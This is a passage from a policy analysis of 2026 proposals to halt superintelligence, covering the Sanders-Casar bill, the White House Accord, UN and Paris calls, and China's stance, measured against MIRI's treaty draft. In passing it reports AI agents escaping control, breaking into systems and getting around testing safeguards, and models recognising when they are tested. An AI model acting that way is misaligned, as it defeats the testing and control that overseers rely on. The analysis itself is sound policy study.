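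MIRI's earlier work gives some idea of how it would have viewed the bill. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from MIRI researchers that compares possible futures, found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every one except building an off-switch and then halting AI development. It urged the United States to "build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities" and to prepare for international agreements. The bill would do some of both. But if a department issued charters for ever larger models after the pause, the result would be one of the futures the paper warns against. When Brad Sherman proposed his bill in February, MIRI welcomed it and added that international coordination was still necessary. It could easily have responded to Sanders and Casar the same way.

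### Arguments over the bill

Sanders argued that the companies had admitted they were losing control, so it was irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. If a racing car is heading for a cliff, he said, "You hit the brakes." Casar complained that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Both arguments support strict regulation at least as well as a permanent ban. Sanders's simpler argument for the ban itself was that he didn't think people really wanted a superintelligence that might act independently of human control.

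Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), which carried the AP report. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, expected superintelligence to turn out either very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", whereas the bill would make it permanent. These employees' support deserves weight because they know the technology and stand to lose something from a ban, but they are too few, and too self-selected, to show what their colleagues think.

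The most serious objection concerned China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry sets its own rules based on its tolerance for risk. This is a good reply to companies that want voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address the concern of a senator who would gladly regulate OpenAI but fears that a Chinese laboratory would overtake it during the pause. MIRI agrees that a US pause alone wouldn't stop Chinese laboratories.

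The sponsors could defend going first with an argument Casar did not give. If a superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, an American halt would gain some time even if China continued, because it would stop the companies closest to building one. It might also make an American offer to China more believable. But the United States would have less to offer in negotiations if it had already stopped, and six months is not long to negotiate a treaty.

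Sanders urged President Trump to work with Xi Jinping on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Xi was in Washington on a state visit the week the bill came out. But Trump had told the United Nations a day earlier that whoever won superintelligence would win, and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Two people who wanted an agreement with China did not support the ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, asked for "an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi three weeks earlier. He said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Both men were willing to accept verification between rivals, the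 part of MIRI's programme that security officials doubt most, but not the domestic ban, which a legislature could pass without China's consent.

Others worried about science and medicine. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. The bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is consistent with this for now, because specialised scientific models usually take far less computation to train than general-purpose ones. The pause would delay the next generation of general-purpose models, though, including those that are good at biology. Researchers could keep using existing models, but Casar's critics could fairly count the delay as a drawback.

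Some supporters of a ban also worried that, because neither sponsor is a Republican, the public would come to see stopping superintelligence as a left-wing cause before conservatives had settled on a position. The early campaign for the bill did little to reassure them. *Congress*, a petition from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, carried the logo of Daily Kos, a progressive outlet. The opposing view is that somebody has to propose a ban before anyone can negotiate over it, and that Republican politicians were free to write a version they preferred.

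### Prospects before and after the midterms

The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it. Food & Water Watch's petition later listed it as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December.

The short calendar alone made the bill unlikely to pass. Irwin counted about eight remaining session weeks for the Senate in 2026 and six for the House, most of them after the election. House leaders had just cut two weeks from the schedule so members could campaign. Sanders, Casar and Representative Lori Trahan had each asked for hearings on the Hugging Face attack, and 20 representatives had signed Casar's letter to the Speaker, but Irwin found no committee preparing to hold one. When she asked people on Capitol Hill whether Congress would respond to the incidents, she got polite answers that she took to mean no. The only large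 bill Congress still expected to pass was the annual defence authorisation. Members sometimes attach AI measures related to national security to that bill, but adding a new cabinet department would be ambitious.

Even members of Congress who shared the fear of superintelligence wanted less than a ban. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could end in a tyranny of AI agents. He then asked Congress for transparency, testing before and after release, and outside audits. Democrats considering a run for president also moved toward regulation. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI the day before the bill came out, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had just signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Axios suggested that the bill showed Sanders believed there was an audience for much more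 aggressive policy, even if his own efforts failed.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but the bill will still expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, as all bills that have not become law do. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it under new numbers, and could then change the definition or find a Republican sponsor.

The election changed who decides what Congress spends its time on. From January, Democrats will chair the committees and can call the hearings that Republican leaders did not schedule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expected AI to lead the new agenda, with subpoenas as well as hearings. If a company head has to answer questions under oath about a thousand escaped agents, the answers will be on the public record, unlike those given in a private briefing. Casar, who leads the progressives, may also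 gain influence, because a Democratic majority will need their votes.

Passing the bill would still be very hard. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed. To override a veto, the sponsors would need many Republicans to defy him on a subject where he has strong views. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would need Trump's signature. It also judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, which weakens any claim that voters elected the Democrats to ban superintelligence.

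The election result helps testing, audits and reporting rules more than it helps a ban, because many more Democrats already support those measures. The international clause may also have a better chance on its own than as part of the bill. If the House keeps its China committee, Khanna, who supports inspections agreed with Beijing, could become its chair, since a party's senior committee member usually takes the chair when the party wins a majority. The committee held a hearing in June 2025 on why American AI must lead.

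## Government positions on an international agreement, September 2025 to December 2026

By early December 2026, no national government appears to have called for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development. More than 20 wanted stronger oversight of advanced AI, including some international oversight. The Trump administration rejected global governance and relied on voluntary promises from companies. China asked for global rules but did not propose a halt. None of these governments appears to have mentioned MIRI.

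MIRI's draft agreement combines a halt, verification, duties that bind states, and enforcement against violators. The main official positions contain few of these elements:

| Position | Halt | Verification | Binding duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States at the UN, 2025 and 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| White House Accord, signed by Trump and six companies | No | Outside auditors for each company | No | No |
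| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, from more than 20 governments | No | A possible international institution | Mandatory testing, but no treaty requiring it | No |
| Singapore | Rejected | Common standards and testing | A possible UN convention | None proposed |
| Paris Call, from six countries and ten companies | No | Independent evaluation of models | Compliance with national standards | Left to each country |
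| António Guterres, UN Secretary-General | No, but "responsible pacing" | Independent oversight | A global framework of uncertain legal force | None specified |
| China | No | Monitoring, mainly at home | Global rules reached by consensus | None specified between states |

### The White House and the United Nations

At a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The next day the UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting on safe development, poorer countries' access to AI and how national rules fit together. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals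 About Global Power* calls the launch a milestone but notes the American opposition. The Dialogue is only a forum for discussion, so the administration was objecting to something far weaker than MIRI's treaty. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of global agreements even after an AI disaster.

The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to verify compliance. The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. His administration therefore seems to object to foreign control over an industry in which America leads, not to verification in general.

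Kratsios repeated the rejection in February 2026 at an AI summit in New Delhi. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The break-ins by AI agents that summer did not change the policy. Trump restated it in his 22 September speech to the General Assembly, where he also said that whoever won superintelligence would win.

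He did not rule out a deal between two governments. Xi Jinping was in Washington that week, and Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, mentions early efforts by the United States and China to set up a dialogue on AI safety. The two-country council in MIRI's draft agreement might suit an administration that distrusts UN agencies, but the rest of the text would be much harder for Trump to accept. He wants America to win the AI race, and the agreement would end it and let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

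The US administration does take part in international work on AI when the subject is growth. The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina in early September, opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Andy Burnham has promised to work on a global code that year.

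### The White House Accord on "Super Intelligence"

At home the administration preferred voluntary arrangements. On 4 August 2026 it met the leading AI companies, which agreed to a framework that lets the government review their most advanced models. Officials kept the text private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller companies were unhappy about this.

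On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. They also agreed to work to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

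Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, though the signatories left room for future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, which overstates its force because courts enforce a constitution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

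Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is close to the problem of alignment, the basis of MIRI's argument, but MIRI would doubt that any auditor can make that assessment. An auditor can check whether a company ran its tests and reported the results. But if the model recognised that it was being tested, the problem Bourgon had raised with Canadian MPs, even an honest auditor might approve a dangerous system.

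The White House set the accord's first deadlines in December. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies (its list names SpaceX, which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The deadlines leave the accord voluntary and place no limit on what the companies may build.

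The accord's name can be confusing because the administration and MIRI use "superintelligence" differently. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the administration's term includes even a program that sorts email. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. MIRI uses the word for a kind of system that nobody has built yet, and the accord doesn't forbid such systems or ask companies to slow their work on them.

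The new name also makes Trump's remarks harder to interpret, because his comment at the UN about winning superintelligence may have been about AI in general. Officials who have adopted the name could also mistake campaigners' proposals to ban superintelligence for proposals to ban all AI. Basu reports that Trump asked Congress to write the new name into law. If Congress did so and also passed the Sanders-Casar bill, federal law would ban superintelligence while encouraging AI under the name "Super Intelligence."

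Trump was under some pressure to act. The Straits Times reported that in a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Trump said he might also set up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. At the same event he supported building data centres quickly, which would add to the computing power that MIRI wants governments to register and restrict.

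### Calls for control at the United Nations

Other governments and UN officials went further than Trump. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote to states and AI developers on 14 September 2026 about "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, adds that Türk wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, until researchers had made it safe. Such a limit would cover part of what MIRI wants to stop and, like MIRI's halt, would last until a safety condition was met. But Türk can only advise governments, and asking them to press companies is less than calling for a treaty.

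A week later the leaders of Finland and Norway published the largest joint statement of the period. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) first listed the president of the European Commission and leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list.

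The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real computer systems. They cited scientists and executives who feared that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and they asked for three things:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
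- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of ability.

The proposed institution is the closest any large group of governments came to MIRI's design. It would combine verification with an agreed signal for states to act. But the leaders did not say what states should do after the signal brought them together, and MIRI wants that settled in advance. The signal would also depend on what a system can do. MIRI rejected that test because it may come too late, so states might not meet until the system already exists.

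The leaders asked for mandatory testing in their statement, but they did not use the word "binding", and signing it did not oblige any of them to pass a law. Press reports made the statement sound firmer. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described a demand for binding safety measures, and Garekar wrote of binding oversight by governments.

UN officials and company heads also spoke out that week. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that a UN-backed scientific panel described current safeguards as "unravelling". Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. Pacing could mean anything from brief delays for testing to a long pause, so governments with very different plans could support it.

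On 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Brakel says the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems. These inspectors would test systems that the companies continued to build, unlike the inspectors in MIRI's draft agreement.

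Brakel called these proposals excellent first steps and warned governments not to shield the companies from lawsuits in return. He also asked states to invest in hardware verification (technical ways to check how chips are used) so that China and the United States could one day make a deal. This investment would probably help MIRI's cause more than anything else governments could do short of a treaty, because Bateman and many of the security practitioners surveyed in 2026 had doubts about a treaty partly because they were unsure whether anyone could check compliance.

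### Singapore's case for a treaty without a halt

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He suggested that an institution might do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. But he said it was "too late to call for a halt", because the United States and China were rivals and companies had huge financial incentives to continue. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common international legal framework.

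His position shows that a government can want a treaty on AI and still reject the one MIRI called for. He rejected it despite taking the danger seriously. According to Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026), he called loss of control "a very real risk" at the Asia Society in New York and said that anyone who claims absolute control of the kill switch "is fooling you".

This is a problem for the analogy he used in both places, that AI is like a fast car that needs good brakes. If even the maker can't be sure that the kill switch works, the brakes may fail, and it becomes easier to defend driving more slowly or stopping. His point about rivalry, like Lord Markham's in the Lords, is a better argument against a one-sided halt than against a treaty that binds both rivals. The stronger part of his argument is that neither rival seems willing to sign such a treaty.

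A framework convention would also take time. The UN's climate convention, adopted in 1992, set out general principles and created institutions but contained no binding national emissions targets. States agreed on binding targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005 and which the United States never ratified. At the same pace, binding limits under an AI convention could take effect after superintelligence had already been built.

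Guterres set a shorter timetable on 23 November, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reports that he wanted independent oversight to back it. That could include verification, but he didn't ask for a halt, and a "framework" might be anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the work. If the result is a treaty, it would bind the United States only if the country chose to join.

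### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it. All but France had already signed the September call. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Four civil-society organisations joined, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, but MIRI did not.

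The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), it should cover misuse and risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Two of the leading developers had therefore signed a text that treats misalignment, MIRI's central concern, as a real risk. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings from evaluations. Macron listed shared alerts about serious incidents among the results of the meeting.

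None of this requires anyone to stop developing AI once it reaches a given level of ability. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but accepted no shared limits on risk. The testing would take place only "where appropriate", and the declaration has no deadlines. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. The shutdown mechanisms have the same limits as the kill switches proposed in Congress and the UK Parliament.

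The strongest promise is to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' supervision, so its effect depends on the country. The United States did not sign the declaration and relies on voluntary commitments at home. The promise therefore adds little for OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, unless the US government writes standards it is prepared to enforce.

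The copy of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on the French presidency's website lists verification, transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas in which the participants wanted quick results. The Canadian copy has the same sentence without verification. The difference may be only a drafting slip, and neither version sets up a system of inspection.

China, Google and Meta also did not sign in Paris. Google and Meta had joined the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they do accept some voluntary commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had attacked Sanders's April forum, took part in the discussions, which suggests that the administration will discuss safety with other governments even if it won't sign what they write.

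Signing the Paris Call also did not make France want to slow AI development. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported on 3 December that Macron wanted Europe to keep up with the United States and China. His positions are consistent because the Paris Call was written to make rapid development safer. A government that accepted MIRI's argument could not consistently support rapid development, at least of the most advanced general-purpose models.

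### China's official position

China's leaders have been more willing than Trump to ask for global rules. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a danger that is obvious but ignored. He said China was ready to discuss robust rules within the UN framework. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. A year later, Xi Jinping told the World AI Forum that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control", and asked for a global framework based on consensus.

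China's domestic planning reflects some of the same worries. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* points out that China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. A framework from TC 260, a Chinese standards committee, mentions AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction and AI that copies itself without permission. On 3 November 2026, the state planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

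The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* appeared that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi exists to explain the party's thinking to its members, so its editors probably wouldn't have printed the warning if the leadership considered the subject absurd, though the essay doesn't commit the government to anything.

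In these statements, Chinese officials accept that AI might escape control and want international rules, but they do not ask for a halt. Safety standards for the whole life of a system imply that companies will continue to build such systems. The monitoring Xi described would help a government watch its own developers, but he did not offer to let foreign inspectors in. None of the statements specifies a penalty for a country that breaks the global rules.

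### MIRI's reading of China and its critics

Joe Rogero's memo for MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), collects such statements. Rogero argues that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The memo responds to sceptics in Washington who assume that China would refuse a treaty. The April version opened with Ding's warning. By July it opened with Xi's, and MIRI updated it again on 13 October.

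The thesis is well supported as a claim that Chinese officials are willing to talk. The speakers include the president and a vice premier, and the Qiushi essay, which appeared after the October update, adds further support. But the memo collects favourable statements, so it can't show how often Chinese officials express the opposite view or what they do in practice. Engaging on governance is also a much smaller commitment than a halt. Balakrishnan, for example, is willing to engage on governance but thinks a halt is out of the question.

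*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an older and more sceptical essay, argues that a government's domestic AI rules reveal little about its attitude to arms control. A country can regulate its nuclear power stations strictly without wanting to give up any warheads. The objection applies to the legislation China announced in November, which could both make Chinese AI safer and strengthen the country's AI industry.

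The essay also argues that a Chinese scientist would be unlikely to risk raising a foreign treaty proposal with anyone in the Politburo, especially while Washington was trying to cripple Chinese AI. This is less plausible now that Xi himself speaks about loss of control and scientists such as Zeng Yi and Xue Lan discuss it openly with Americans. The essay's other claim, that China wants to win and will not settle for parity or second place, is harder to dismiss. Balakrishnan gave a historical reason for it in New York, saying that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation as a result, and has no intention of missing the next one.

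Under MIRI's draft agreement, China would get an equal seat and a veto over a technology in which it trails, and would no longer have to fear an American company reaching superintelligence first. But a freeze would leave the United States with better models, and American inspectors would enter Chinese data centres. A Chinese leader who believed the Qiushi essay's warning about human survival might accept those disadvantages, but one who expected China to catch up probably would not.

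*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* found that a treaty plan from ControlAI would probably struggle in China because it rested on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work. MIRI's plan depends less on Chinese institutions policing themselves, since American intelligence services would do much of the checking. Chinese officials would still have to register large clusters of chips honestly, including any that belonged to the army.

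Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe another constraint in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which prominent Chinese experts set up as a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, faces substantial challenges at home and growing tension with other countries. As its name indicates, it has to serve development as well as safety. Foreign governments can use it to exchange research and test results, which Beijing can approve more easily than a limit on training.

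The two governments also disagree about where to negotiate. Ding wanted rules under the UN, while Trump's officials reject control by international bodies. MIRI's two-country arrangement would require China to give up its preferred forum and the United States to give up its chance to extend its lead. China could show more interest in verification without giving up much by agreeing to one of the early steps in MIRI's appendix, such as advance notice of large training runs or a joint test of inspection methods. As far as is known, neither government had publicly proposed either step to the other by early December.
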